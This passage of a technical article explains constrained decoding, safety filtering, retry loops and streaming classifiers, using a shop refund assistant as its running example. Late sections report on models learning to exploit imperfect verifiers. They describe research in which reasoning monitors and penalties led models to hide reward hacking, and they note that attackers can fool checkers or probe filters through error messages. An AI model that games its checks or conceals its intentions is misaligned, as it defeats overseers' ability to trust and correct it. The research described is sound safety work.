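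One of their examples is a function that has already converted some text into a number called `num`. The model has written `parseInt(num`, but `parseInt` expects text. Without constraints, CodeLlama 34B continued with `, 10)`, which does not compile. A syntax constraint would have allowed this because the brackets and commas are correctly placed. The type constraint forbids the comma because the argument is still a number at that point. It allows `.toString()`, which converts the number to text, and the model continued with that.

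The automaton behind this constraint builds the structure of the program as the model writes it, and records each variable and its type. If an unfinished expression has the wrong type, the software searches for chains of operations that would lead from its current type to the required one, and allows the expression to continue only along those chains.

Such a check is too slow to run on the whole vocabulary. With full masking, every task in the experiment exceeded a five-minute limit. The software therefore draws a token first and checks only that one. If the token fails, the software sets its probability to zero, rescales the others and draws again. This gives the same distribution as full masking, because removing a forbidden token does not change the relative odds of the allowed ones. With Gemma 2 2B, the smallest model tested, the first token passed in 99.4% of cases. Generation still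 took 39% longer on one benchmark and 52% longer on the other.

Mündler and colleagues tested six models with 2 to 34 billion parameters. When the models wrote new programs or translated existing ones from Python, the constraint reduced compilation errors by 75% on the HumanEval benchmark and by 52% on MBPP. A perfect syntax constraint would have removed only 9% and 5%. Because the prototype covers only part of TypeScript, the researchers applied the constraint only to programs that had failed to compile without it. Some of the improvement may therefore come from generating those programs a second time.

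The share of programs that passed their tests rose much less, by 3.5% in relative terms for new programs and 5% for translations. Most programs already compiled without the constraint, and some that compiled only because of it still did the wrong thing. The gain was 37% for repairing programs that did not compile.

Li, Rahili and Zhao go further by guaranteeing that every script in a small video game scripting language runs without errors and eventually stops. They do this by restricting the language and the functions a script can call.

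### The guarantee

Every output that finishes with the end symbol satisfies the specification if the mask allows the end symbol only when the text is complete and valid, and allows any other token only when the resulting text can still be extended into a valid output.

The proof is by induction. The empty text is a completable prefix if any valid output exists, and each allowed token leaves another completable prefix. The end symbol is allowed only when the text is valid, so any text that ends with it is valid. The process also never runs out of allowed tokens, because some character can always follow a text that is completable but not complete, and vocabularies include all common characters as single tokens.

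The guarantee holds even if the mask blocks some valid outputs. Mündler and colleagues require type annotations in places where TypeScript makes them optional, which rules out some correct programs but makes the check manageable.

The guarantee also assumes that the model eventually finishes, which the mask does not ensure.

### Dead ends

Some masks check only whether the text so far breaks a rule. The model can then reach a dead end, where the text has not broken a rule yet but cannot be finished without breaking one.

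Suppose the assistant has to divide a £50 refund among three items, with at most £20 for each. A mask that checks only the tokens written so far allows £5 for the first item. The other two items can then take at most £40, so the total cannot reach £50. The model carries on for a few more tokens until the mask allows none. Z is then zero, so the software has nothing to rescale and must give up, break the rule, or backtrack and try another path. A mask that also checks whether the output can still be completed forbids any first amount below £10.

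Developers cannot use an ordinary compiler to identify forbidden tokens as the model writes. As Mündler and colleagues note, compilers check whole programs, so they reject an unfinished program even if one more line would make it correct. Developers need a separate tool that checks whether a partial output can still be completed correctly, and for some specifications this takes far more computation than checking a finished output.

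### Replies that never finish

A model can follow the specification without ever finishing, for example by writing a JSON string that never closes. Mündler and colleagues found a case in TypeScript. CodeLlama 34B was about to call `.sort` on a number, but numbers have no such function. The constraint blocked it, and the model wrote `.toString()` instead. It then added one valid text operation after another (cut, split, reverse, join, split again) and never ended the line. The experiment stopped generating each program after 300 seconds, and a program cut off this way does not compile.

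The constraint contributed to the problem here by forcing the model to continue from text it would not otherwise have generated. From there, the model's probabilities did not lead to a sensible ending.

Developers can prevent this by writing a length limit into the specification. If a reply may have at most 200 tokens, the mask can forbid any token that would leave too little room for even the shortest valid ending. The model then has to close any open brackets before it reaches the limit. The result will be valid, though it may not be a good answer.

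Without such a mask, the service's own limit cuts the reply off. OpenAI's current guide to *Structured Outputs*, a feature that makes replies follow a developer's format, warns that a reply that reaches the token limit may be incomplete and may not match the format. The company's reference page *Cancel a response* lists two possible reasons for an incomplete reply, `max_output_tokens` for the length limit and `content_filter` for a safety filter.

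Anthropic's *Structured outputs* promises replies that are "Always valid" and attributes this to constrained decoding. That promise has to be read with Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, which describes a field in every successful response that gives the reason the reply stopped. The value `max_tokens` means the reply reached the developer's limit, and `model_context_window_exceeded` means it filled all the space the model has for text.

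An application should check these fields before it uses the reply. A cut-off JSON object is usually easy to spot because its closing bracket is missing. But if the shop's software repairs such replies by adding the bracket, `{"refund": 12` becomes a refund of £12, even if the model was in the middle of writing 120.

### No room to refuse

The shop's refund format allows only a number. Suppose somebody asks for a refund on another customer's order. The assistant should refuse, but a refusal in words breaks the format, so the mask blocks it. The model can still write a positive number such as 80, which would approve the refund. If it writes 0 instead, the shop's software cannot distinguish a refusal from a decision that the customer is owed nothing.

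OpenAI and Anthropic both treat a refusal as an exception to the format. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* says that the model can still refuse an unsafe request, and that the refusal appears in a separate field so that applications can detect it. OpenAI promises valid JSON only if the reply contains no refusal and is not interrupted. Anthropic marks a refusal with the stop reason `refusal` and advises developers to read the accompanying details and retry on a fallback model.

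A developer who applies a mask to a downloaded model gets none of this automatically. The specification has to include a way to refuse, such as a second permitted form with a field for the reason: `{"refused": "not the account holder"}`. Similarly, if the format requires an order date and the customer never gave one, the model has to invent a date unless the format also accepts "unknown".

Whoever writes the specification decides what the model is able to write, so a specification from an untrusted party must itself be checked.

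### Valid form, wrong content

In the worked example, the mask left a 5% chance that the model would continue 80 into 800 or more. Rule A allows both 80 and 800. The shop can tighten the grammar by generating a new one for each request, which *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* calls an input-dependent grammar. If the customer has already received £120 that day, the grammar for the next reply can allow only whole numbers from 0 to 80. The mask then enforces rule C for that reply, but it cannot check whether the customer deserves the money.

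Masking can also make the content worse. Tuccio and colleagues give the example of a model that is about to write "great" or "huge", but the grammar allows neither. The remaining words are all improbable, but "real" is slightly more probable than the others, so the model writes "real disaster" when the correct output was "major success".

Constrained decoding does little to protect free-text fields, since a JSON string may contain nearly any characters. In the title of a 2026 thread on OpenAI's community forum, a user reports fragments of foreign scripts and leaked reasoning inside string values. In another thread, a user reports invented content when the source data is thin. These are individual complaints, so they don't show how common such errors are, but a format check would not catch any of them.

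A program can also follow security rules and still be wrong. *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation* (Fu, Baker and colleagues, 2024) required programs to include known safeguards, such as a check that a position in a list exists. This raised the share of CodeGen's programs that were both secure and correct from about 34% to 51%. Nearly half still failed, because including a safeguard does not make the rest of the program right.

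### Filtering by a learned safety score

No grammar describes harmful advice. For rules about meaning, the software can replace the parser with a trained classifier that estimates how the reply is likely to turn out. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, developed a method of this kind. It relies on the value of a prefix:

V(prefix) = the probability that the model, continuing on its own from this prefix, ends in a safe reply

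The filter allows a token only if the value after that token is at least a threshold c, and rescales the probabilities of the allowed tokens as usual. It is stricter than a grammar mask because it requires a large enough share of the likely continuations to be safe, whereas a grammar mask allows a token if even one valid continuation exists, however improbable.

If the values were exact, the filtered model would be at least as likely as the original to give a safe reply to any prompt. It also could not reach a dead end after the first token, because the value of a prefix is the probability-weighted average of the values after each possible next token. If the prefix reaches the threshold, at least one next token does too.

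The main guarantee concerns needless interventions, in which the filter changes a reply that would have been safe anyway. These are the filter's false alarms. Suppose that, for some prompt, 900 of 1,000 replies would be safe, and c is 0.2. Consider the replies whose value drops below 0.2 at some point. Fewer than one in five of them will turn out safe, so there are at least four unsafe replies for every safe one. Only 100 replies are unsafe in total, so the filter can disturb at most 25 safe ones, or 2.8% of the 900. In general, if p is the probability that the unfiltered model replies safely, the share of safe replies that the filter disturbs is at most

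c / (1 − c) × (1 − p) / p

Nobody knows the exact values, so in practice a small classifier estimates them from the model's internal activations. The bound no longer holds for estimates, and Einbinder and colleagues replace it with a calibration step. They take a set of safe replies not used in training and record the lowest score each one reaches. They then set c so that at most a chosen share α of such replies would ever fall below it. This limits needless interventions to a share α of safe replies, however accurate the classifier is, as long as future safe replies resemble those in the calibration set. It doesn't limit how many unsafe replies the filter misses, and a poor classifier leads to a lenient threshold that lets more of them through.

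To save time, the software draws one token and scores it. If the score is below the threshold, it draws up to 39 more tokens and takes the first that meets the threshold. If none does, it uses the token with the highest score.

On HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations that includes many harmful requests, 84% of the unfiltered replies were safe. With the filter, the results were:

| Limit on needless interventions (α) | Safe replies | Helpful replies | Replies left unchanged | Fallback rate |
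|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83% | 50% | 83% | 0.5% |
| 25% | 90% | 48% | 64% | 1.5% |
| 45% | 94% | 45% | 44% | 4.5% |
| 65% | 96% | 43% | 31% | 9.5% |
| 85% | 96% | 42% | 13% | 68% |

At the strictest limit, the filter had no measurable effect on safety. Raising the share of safe replies from 84% to 94% required allowing the filter to disturb up to 45% of the replies that were already safe. Helpfulness fell partly because the scoring counted compliance with harmful requests as helpful.

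Einbinder and colleagues also tested three earlier methods that use a safety score during generation. All three changed every reply, while the value filter left many untouched and stayed closer to the original model for the same level of safety. When the team added random noise to the scores, the filter gave safer replies than controlled decoding, one of the three methods, in 11 of 12 comparisons.

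Llama 3.1 8B, a language model, labelled replies as safe or unsafe, both for training the classifier and for the final results. The research team agreed with its labels on 256 of 280 sampled replies (91%). The filter also made some replies worse. In one example, the original model declined to explain how to make a petrol bomb, while the filtered version switched partway through its reply and began to describe one.

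The calibration assumes future prompts come from the same source as the earlier ones. An attacker who looks for prompts the classifier misjudges breaks this assumption. Even when the assumption holds, the method does not limit misses.

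## Rejecting a finished output and trying again

Unlike constrained decoding, rejection with retry only has to check finished text, so the checker can be an ordinary compiler, a set of unit tests or a second language model. However, this method wastes the computation used to generate rejected drafts.

### The algorithm

The developer first sets a budget of n tries and prepares a fallback, such as a refusal or a message that passes the customer to a person. Then:

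1. The model writes a complete draft from the original prompt, and the server holds it back.
2. The checker examines the draft.
3. If the draft passes, the server releases it.
4. If the draft fails, the software discards it and goes back to step 1. The next prompt contains nothing from the failed draft.
5. After n failures, the server releases the fallback.

*Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) describes the same loop without a budget. This version never releases an invalid draft, but it may run for a very long time.

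Retrying only works if the software draws tokens at random. If it always takes the most probable token, every retry produces the same draft. While setting up an experiment on code for *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) found that the model returned a byte-identical program on every try.

### What an exact check delivers

Assume for now that the checker never errs. Let P(y) be the probability that the model writes the output y on one try, and let a be the acceptance rate, which is then the total probability of all valid outputs. The software releases a valid output y on try k if the first k − 1 drafts fail and the model then writes y. If the tries are independent, this happens with probability (1 − a)^(k−1) × P(y). Adding up over all k gives

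P(y) × (1 + (1 − a) + (1 − a)² + …) = P(y) / a

This is the conditional distribution, the model's own distribution restricted to valid outputs and rescaled. Suppose the model writes one valid reply with probability 0.3, another with probability 0.1 and something invalid with probability 0.6. Then a is 0.4, and the software releases the two valid replies with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25, so the first is still three times as likely as the second. Kim and colleagues treat this distribution as the ideal because no other distribution over valid outputs is closer to the original model's.

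If the server is limited to n tries and each is accepted with probability a, all of them fail with probability (1 − a)^n, in which case the server releases the fallback. The drafts it releases keep the same proportions as before.

Without a budget, the software needs an average of E = 1/a tries. It always makes a first try, and with probability 1 − a that try is rejected and the software starts over, so E = 1 + (1 − a)E. If 80% of the shop assistant's drafts are valid JSON, the software needs 1.25 tries on average, and five tries in a row fail about three times in 10,000.

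### Long outputs and hard prompts

The acceptance rate falls quickly with length if every step can break the rule. If each step succeeds with probability q, given that all earlier steps did, an output of k steps passes with probability a = q^k. For q = 0.99:

| Steps | Acceptance rate | Average tries | Chance that five tries all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 1.1 | under 0.001% |
| 100 | 37% | 2.7 | 10% |
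| 500 | 0.66% | 152 | 97% |
| 1,000 | 0.0043% | about 23,000 | 99.98% |

An error rate of 1% per step makes retrying impractical for a long reply, though it hardly matters for a short one. In *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*, Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) avoid restarting by rejecting and redrawing single tokens, as Mündler and colleagues did for type errors.

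Retrying can be just as inefficient when the required format is strict. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) reports that when Llama 3.1 8B wrote test files for the database SQLite, only 2 of 500 samples had the required format. At that rate, a valid file takes 250 tries on average, and a 95% chance of getting one takes about 750. Two successes are too few for a precise estimate, but at any plausible rate a valid file would still take many tries.

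Developers can raise the acceptance rate by stating the rule in the prompt or by fine-tuning the model. Kim and colleagues train a copy of the model to approximate the original's conditional distribution, meaning its distribution over outputs that satisfy the rule, and then reject any of the copy's drafts that break the rule. Far fewer drafts fail, and every released output still satisfies the rule. However, the outputs follow the copy's conditional distribution, which may differ slightly from the original model's.

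An average acceptance rate can also mislead, because some prompts are much harder than others. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that Llama 3 8B solves the average competition mathematics problem 27% of the time. If it had that chance on every problem, ten tries would produce at least one correct solution 96% of the time. The measured solve rates for individual problems give 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. The shop's 80% can mislead in the same way. Most requests may pass on the first try while a few fail every time and use up all the retries the shop allows.

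### Showing the model what went wrong

After a failure, many systems add the failed draft and the error message to the prompt and ask for a correction. The model then samples from P(y | prompt, failed draft, error message), whereas a fresh retry would sample from P(y | prompt). The proof above no longer applies, and the acceptance rate can change with every round.

*How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) measured such repair loops with seven models from Meta, Alibaba and Google. Each model had up to five attempts at each of 257 short Python problems and saw the error message after each failure. The share of problems solved rose by 16 to 30 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained the most, going from 63.8% after the first attempt to 93.8% after the fifth. Its second attempt solved 64% of the remaining problems, but its third, fourth and fifth solved only 38%, 20% and 6% of those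 still left, so the last attempts went mostly to problems it could not solve. The models fixed about 77% of errors caused by an undefined name, but only about 45% of those in which the program ran and gave a wrong result.

*Is Three the Magic Number?* (2026) found a similar pattern across several software engineering tools, with most of the gain coming in the first three or four repair steps. How a tool checked its results and worded its feedback mattered more than which model it used.

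A second attempt helps on its own, so a gain over a single attempt doesn't show that the error message helped. Verma separated the two effects with Qwen2.5-Coder, a family of small coding models, on 378 Python tasks with up to eight retries. The smallest model solved 56.6% of the tasks at the first attempt. Fresh retries raised this to 74.9%, while retries that included the failed program and the test output raised it to only 68.8%. Replacing the test output with a bare notice that the program was wrong also gave 68.8%, so the diagnostic information had no measurable benefit.

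Models appear to do worse when shown their failed program because they copy it. With that program in the prompt, 33% to 68% of retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2% to 14% of fresh retries. The disadvantage shrank as the models' first attempts improved, and it was no longer statistically significant for the largest model, which had seven billion parameters. Arimbur also found that repair does better relative to fresh sampling when models are more capable. Today's leading models are far stronger than any in these two experiments, so error messages probably help them more than Verma's results suggest.

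Another concern with safety rules is that an error message gives the model information about the checker. If the filter for rule D returns "blocked: contains a street address", the next draft may describe the same house in words the filter does not recognise. A draft that passes after several rounds of such messages is weaker evidence of compliance than one that passes without them.

### When the checker errs

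Rule D has no exact check, so some of the drafts that pass will be bad. Let b be the share of the model's drafts that are bad, m the checker's miss rate and f its false-alarm rate. A draft passes if it is bad and the checker misses it, or if it is good and the checker does not flag it:

a = bm + (1 − b)(1 − f)

The share of passing drafts that are bad is bm/a. With unlimited retries some draft eventually passes, so bm/a is also the probability that the customer receives a bad reply. With at most n tries, the probability is

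(bm / a) × (1 − (1 − a)^n)

Iyengar proves the matching formula for good outputs. The chance of delivering a good output grows with the number of tries, but it levels off at the share of passing drafts that are good.

The table applies these formulas to a checker with m = 0.05 and f = 0.02.

| Bad drafts (b) | Tries allowed | Customer gets a bad reply | Customer gets a good reply | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
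| 10% | 1 | 0.5% | 88.2% | 11.3% |
| 10% | 5 | 0.6% | 99.4% | under 0.01% |
| 10% | unlimited | 0.6% | 99.4% | 0% |
| 99% | 1 | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| 99% | 5 | 22% | 4% | 74% |
| 99% | unlimited | 83% | 17% | 0% |

At b = 0.10, retrying replaces nearly all of the fallbacks with good replies. At b = 0.99, nearly every draft for the prompt is bad, perhaps because a customer has manipulated the assistant into putting somebody else's address in its replies. The checker still catches 95% of the bad drafts, but each retry is another chance to miss one, and there are hardly any good drafts to release.

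Real checkers can be much worse. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifiers, cites a language model that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers to mathematics problems and rejected 16.2% of right ones. At b = 0.10, unlimited retries with such a checker would deliver a bad output 4.3% of the time. A specialised model, AceMath-7B-RM, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. Retrying with it would deliver a bad output 0.4% of the time and take 1.8 tries on average. The two results come from different test sets (the second used artificially corrupted answers), but they show why a strict checker suits retrying when most drafts are good, since a false alarm then only leads to another draft.

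Attackers can make a checker's miss rate much higher than in ordinary use. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Llama 3 70B accepted an average of 80.6% of wrong answers when they consisted of a single symbol or a stock opening phrase. With m that high and b at 0.99, even a single try delivers a bad output about 80% of the time.

### Refuse or retry

For a given prompt, another try can never reduce the chance of delivering a bad reply. It gives up a safe fallback for a draft that may be good. If a good reply is worth G to the shop, a bad one costs H and the fallback counts as zero, another try is worthwhile, leaving aside the cost of computing it, only if

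(1 − b)(1 − f) × G > bm × H

At b = 0.10, retrying is better unless the harm of a bad reply is more than 176 times the value of a good one. At b = 0.99, refusing is better unless the value of a good reply is more than five times the harm of a bad one.

The shop doesn't know b for a new prompt, but a failed draft is evidence that b is high. Say that 99% of prompts are ordinary, with b = 0.10, and 1% are hostile, with b = 0.99. A draft fails 11% of the time on an ordinary prompt and 94% of the time on a hostile one. Bayes' rule then gives these probabilities:

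| Failures so far | Prompt is hostile | Next draft is bad, if it passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 8% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 41% | 4.3% |
| 3 | 85% | 24% |
| 4 | 98% | 64% |

With this mix of prompts, the first retry adds little risk, but a fourth adds a great deal. If 10% of prompts were hostile, a draft that passed on the first retry would already be bad 5% of the time. Refusing after one failure is therefore safer when attacks are common, or when a bad reply does far more damage than a refusal, such as by disclosing personal data. Rule A's check is exact, so the shop can retry as often as is practical.

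All these figures assume that, for a given prompt, each draft and each verdict is independent of the earlier ones. In practice, drafts for the same prompt resemble one another, and a checker that misses one bad draft will often miss the next. In the extreme case, the checker would miss every bad draft for 5% of prompts and none for the rest. Five tries at b = 0.99 would then deliver a bad reply about 5% of the time, compared with 22% under independence, because nearly all the misses would come on the first try. But an attacker who could find the prompts in that 5% would get a bad reply almost every time.

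Adding judges also helps less when their errors are correlated. Iyengar found that a third of wrong answers on one mathematics benchmark fooled at least six of eight language-model judges. On that benchmark, a majority vote among judges lowered the highest share of correct answers that retrying could reach, because voting raised the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right answers. Voting did not lower this maximum on a set of science questions.

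### Holding the reply back or streaming it

When the server holds back the whole reply, every retry adds to the customer's wait. If a draft takes six seconds and the acceptance rate is 0.8, the customer waits 7.5 seconds on average for the first word, plus the time for the checks. The server can shorten the wait by generating several drafts in parallel, though it then spends compute on drafts it may not need. It should fix the order of the drafts beforehand and release the first one in that order that passes, since releasing whichever passing draft finishes first would favour short replies.

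Streaming removes most of the wait, but the user keeps whatever appeared before the filter cut the reply off. The amount that leaks depends on how often the filter checks and how quickly it detects a problem. The classifier in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) labels each token as safe, unsafe or potentially controversial as soon as the model generates it, so the service can interrupt at any point. But a few tokens are often too little to judge by. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks whole sentences instead. While its classifier examines one sentence, the model writes the next into a hidden buffer. The user sees only sentences that have passed, with a delay of about one sentence.

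On average across five benchmarks, SentGuard flagged 90.5% of unsafe replies within two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.4% of safe ones. The next table gives the results Yu and colleagues report for WildGuardTest, which other researchers built.

| Classifier | Unsafe replies flagged at the first sentence | By the second | By the sixth | Safe replies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SentGuard | 83% | 89% | 94% | 4.5% |
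| WildGuard 7B | 65% | 71% | 79% | 11.0% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, streaming version | 34% | 53% | 67% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.5, without special training | 23% | 39% | 73% | 16.3% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 37% | 42% | 60% | 7.7% |

SentGuard's advantage is mostly timing. When the classifiers judged complete replies, SentGuard averaged 88.7 out of 100 across the five benchmarks, compared with 88.3 for WildGuard and 88.5 for the Qwen3Guard version designed for complete replies. Yu and colleagues trained SentGuard on replies cut off at various points, with extra examples from around the sentence where the harm begins. The forecasting filter in *Predict, Don't React* does not need anyone to mark the exact token at which a reply becomes unsafe.

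Checking a reply repeatedly also makes a false alarm more likely. A filter with a 1% false-alarm rate per sentence will flag a safe reply of 20 sentences about 18% of the time if its errors are independent. On Yu and colleagues' own benchmark, which includes the model's reasoning as well as its answer, three classifiers designed for complete replies each flagged 45% to 59% of safe replies at some point.

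On WildGuardTest, even SentGuard let at least two sentences reach the user in about one in nine unsafe replies. A single sentence can be enough to break rule D. The shop could stream replies to general questions and hold any reply the assistant writes after reading a customer's records until it has been checked.

### Rejection as a training signal

Retrying doesn't change the model, but developers can also train it on the checker's verdicts, either by fine-tuning it on drafts that passed or by rewarding it for passing. The model then becomes more likely to produce whatever the checker accepts, including bad drafts that the checker fails to catch.

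With the earlier figures of b = 0.10 and m = 0.05, training a model to reproduce only the accepted drafts would reduce its bad outputs from 10% to about 0.6%. But if the checker always gives the same verdict on the same kind of output, the remaining bad outputs are all of kinds it misses, so its miss rate would rise from 5% to nearly 100%. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) warns that models trained on feedback from imperfect verifiers may learn to exploit their weaknesses.

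This matters particularly for checkers that read a model's reasoning, which many current models write out before they answer. In *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper, OpenAI used one language model to read another's reasoning and look for reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward through a shortcut, such as making the tests pass without solving the task. Reading the reasoning can reveal far more than checking actions and outputs alone. Adding the monitor's verdict to the training reward produced more capable and better-aligned agents when the training pressure was light, but under heavier pressure the agents learned to hide their intentions.

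Google has since reported its own case, which Dragan and Popa (2026) describe in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. In one training run, a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from the accompanying safety report, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while features associated with hacking became 26% more frequent in the model's solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the features associated with hacking track the number of shortcuts, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled.

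In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, the model mentioned its shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. This suggests that penalising the reasoning caused the model to stop mentioning them in the other run. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

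## Why masking and rejection produce different outputs

If masking and rejection with retry apply the same exact rule, they can release exactly the same outputs, but with different probabilities.

### Seventeen valid strings

Suppose a model writes strings of five binary digits and gives each of the 32 possible strings a probability of 1/32. A rule accepts only 00000 and the sixteen strings that begin with 1. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adapted this example from earlier work by Park and colleagues.

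With rejection, the software draws whole strings and discards the invalid ones. Since 17 of the 32 strings are valid, it needs an average of 32/17 tries, or about 1.9. All valid strings are equally likely, so the software returns 00000 with probability 1/17, or 5.9%.

A valid string can begin with 0 or 1, so the mask leaves the model's first-token probabilities at 1/2 each. If the model draws 0, the mask removes 1 at each of the remaining four steps, and the result is 00000. Masking therefore returns 00000 half the time and each of the other sixteen valid strings with probability 1/32.

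Only one of the sixteen possible continuations is valid after a first 0, while all sixteen are valid after a first 1, but the mask treats the two tokens alike.

The general formulas show where the difference comes from. Let P(y) be the probability that the unconstrained model writes the output y, and let a be the acceptance rate. Rejection releases a valid y with probability

P(y) / a

With masking, let Zₜ be the total probability of the allowed tokens at step t. The software divides by Zₜ at every step, so the probability of y is

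P(y) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ)

For 00000, the values of Z are 1, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 and 1/2. Their product is 1/16, so masking raises the string's probability from 1/32 to (1/32) / (1/16) = 1/2. For a string that begins with 1, every Z is 1 and the probability stays at 1/32.

Rejection divides the probability of every valid output by the same number, which preserves their relative probabilities. Masking divides each output's probability by a different number, which is the product of the model's total probability for the allowed tokens at each step. That product is smallest when the mask removes a lot of probability, so masking most favours outputs that the model reaches only because the mask repeatedly blocks other tokens.

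This also happens in ordinary programming. *AdapTrack* (Li, Li et al., 2025) gives the example of a model completing a call that computes the rank of a matrix in PyTorch 2.0, a machine learning library. The model gave a probability of 57.44% to `matrix_rank`, which that version no longer offers, 19.21% to the correct replacement, `linalg.matrix_rank`, and only 0.20% to `matrix_power`, which computes something else. Masking raised the probability of `matrix_power` to 57.70%. The mask allowed the token `matrix` because some valid function names begin with it. After `matrix_`, the model put 99.59% of its probability on `rank`, but the mask removed that token, and `power` was the most likely one left. Rejection would have produced the correct function 96 times as often as `matrix_power`.

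### Future validity

Masking leaves out the future validity of a prefix x, written Φ(x), which is the probability that the unconstrained model, continuing from x, ends in a valid output. In the example, Φ is 1/16 after a first 0 and 1 after a first 1. Einbinder and colleagues' safety filter uses a similar quantity, with safety in place of validity, as a cut-off, whereas here Φ serves as a weight.

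To restore the conditional distribution, the software multiplies the probability of each token t by the future validity of the prefix it leads to, then rescales:

P*(t | x) = P(t | x) × Φ(xt) / Φ(x)

Dividing by Φ(x) makes the probabilities sum to one, because Φ(x) is the sum of P(t | x) × Φ(xt) over all next tokens. In the example, the weights for the first token are 1/2 × 1/16 = 1/32 for 0 and 1/2 × 1 = 16/32 for 1. Dividing each by their sum, 17/32, gives the correct probabilities, 1/17 and 16/17.

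The general case follows from multiplying these probabilities along a whole output y. Each Φ in a numerator cancels the same Φ in the next denominator, leaving P(y) × Φ(y) / Φ(empty text). Φ(empty text) is the acceptance rate a, and Φ(y) is 1 for a complete valid output, so the result is P(y) / a.

*Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (Nie, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proves that plain masking is exact if, at every step, all allowed tokens have the same future validity. For example, a rule might require the first token to be "Yes" or "No" and allow anything after it. Both tokens then have a future validity of 1, so masking and rejection give the same distribution.

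Computing the future validity Φ exactly is usually impractical. Nie and colleagues show that it is #P-hard for general context-free grammars, the type that describes JSON and most programming languages. This makes it at least as hard as a large class of counting problems for which nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm. The proof uses a model that picks each letter with equal probability. Φ is then the fraction of strings of a given length that are valid, so a program that computed Φ could also count the valid strings of that length for any context-free grammar. That counting problem is known to be #P-complete.

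Kim and colleagues prove a related limit on training. They construct a model that writes a hard puzzle followed by a proposed solution, and an easily checked rule that accepts only correct solutions. A model that reproduced the conditional distribution token by token would reveal whether a given puzzle has a solution, which no fast program can do unless P equals NP. Training therefore cannot, in general, turn a model into an exact sampler for its own valid outputs.

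### How large the gap is

Nie and colleagues measured the gap as total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outputs. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. In the 17-string example, the distance is 1/2 − 1/17, or about 0.44.

With Qwen3-8B, an open model, the gap reached 0.996 on strings of at most 16 brackets nested up to three deep. On small JSON languages with 3 to 24 valid strings, it ranged from 0.17 to 0.68. Speculative decoding, a common way to speed up generation by having a faster method draft tokens for the main model to verify, doesn't change the gap.

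The bracket test is extreme because Qwen3-8B almost never writes a valid bracket string on its own. In a follow-up run, its chance of doing so was about 1 in 70 million, and nearly all of that was the chance of writing the empty string. Rejection would take about 70 million tries and then almost always return the empty string, while masking almost always returns some brackets. Anybody who wanted a bracket string would prefer the masked output, so a large gap does not always mean that masking is worse. With a toy model that wrote valid strings far more often, the gap on the same brackets was 0.42.

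The JSON languages are hard cases too. Each is a short list of exact strings, so a reply with one extra space is invalid. Ordinary schemas accept flexible spacing and free text, which leaves the model far fewer ways to produce invalid output. These schemas also have too many valid outputs for an exact calculation, and Nie and colleagues did not attempt one. They expect masking to be nearly exact for permissive formats, where most allowed tokens lead to a valid ending.

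Simple rules can still produce large gaps if they cap a running total. In another test, the strings had 30 binary digits, of which at most 15 could be 1, and the model wrote 1 with probability 0.7 at every step. With masking, the model reached the limit early and then had to write only zeros, which produced a gap of 0.91. The exact correction lowers the probability of an initial 1 from 0.70 to 0.48, which spreads the ones more evenly. Length limits in a mask have a similar effect, since the model may write a long opening and then have to finish abruptly.

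### Format constraints and task accuracy

For ordinary schemas, the best available evidence is how often models still answer correctly. Any loss of accuracy from asking for a format in the prompt is easy to confuse with the loss from enforcing it with a mask.

*The Format Tax* (2026) attributes most of the accuracy loss to asking for structured output in the prompt. Most open models answered less accurately when asked for it, whether or not a mask enforced the format, while recent closed models lost almost no accuracy. Letting a model reason freely first and format its answer afterwards recovered most of the lost accuracy.

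*Inference for Reasoning Models* reports the opposite for three open models. Asking for JSON changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 percentage points. Enforcing it lowered accuracy by a further 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b (though this figure is noisy) and 25.3 for Llama 3.1 8B.

Model strength explains some of the variation. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% with or without JSON, while Haiku, a smaller Claude model, lost 36 points with JSON. Haiku did much better with a prose prompt that contained equally detailed instructions, so prompt length was not the cause. Strong models can also lose accuracy near the limit of their ability. Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on competition mathematics when it had to answer in JSON.

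None of these comparisons isolates the distortion described above. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2026) comes closer, because it includes a test that changed only the sampling method and kept the same model and grammar. Llama 3.1 8B translated 1,034 questions into SQL, the standard language for database queries. The queries returned the right result 52.5% of the time with masking and 57.6% with rejection. Since every released query satisfied the grammar, the five-point difference comes from which valid queries each method favoured.

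Masking can still be much better than no constraint. Lipkin and colleagues found that masking improved accuracy on all five of their tasks, for instance from 68% to 78% on JSON documents that had to match a schema. These tests counted invalid answers as wrong, so masking gained from every answer it made valid.

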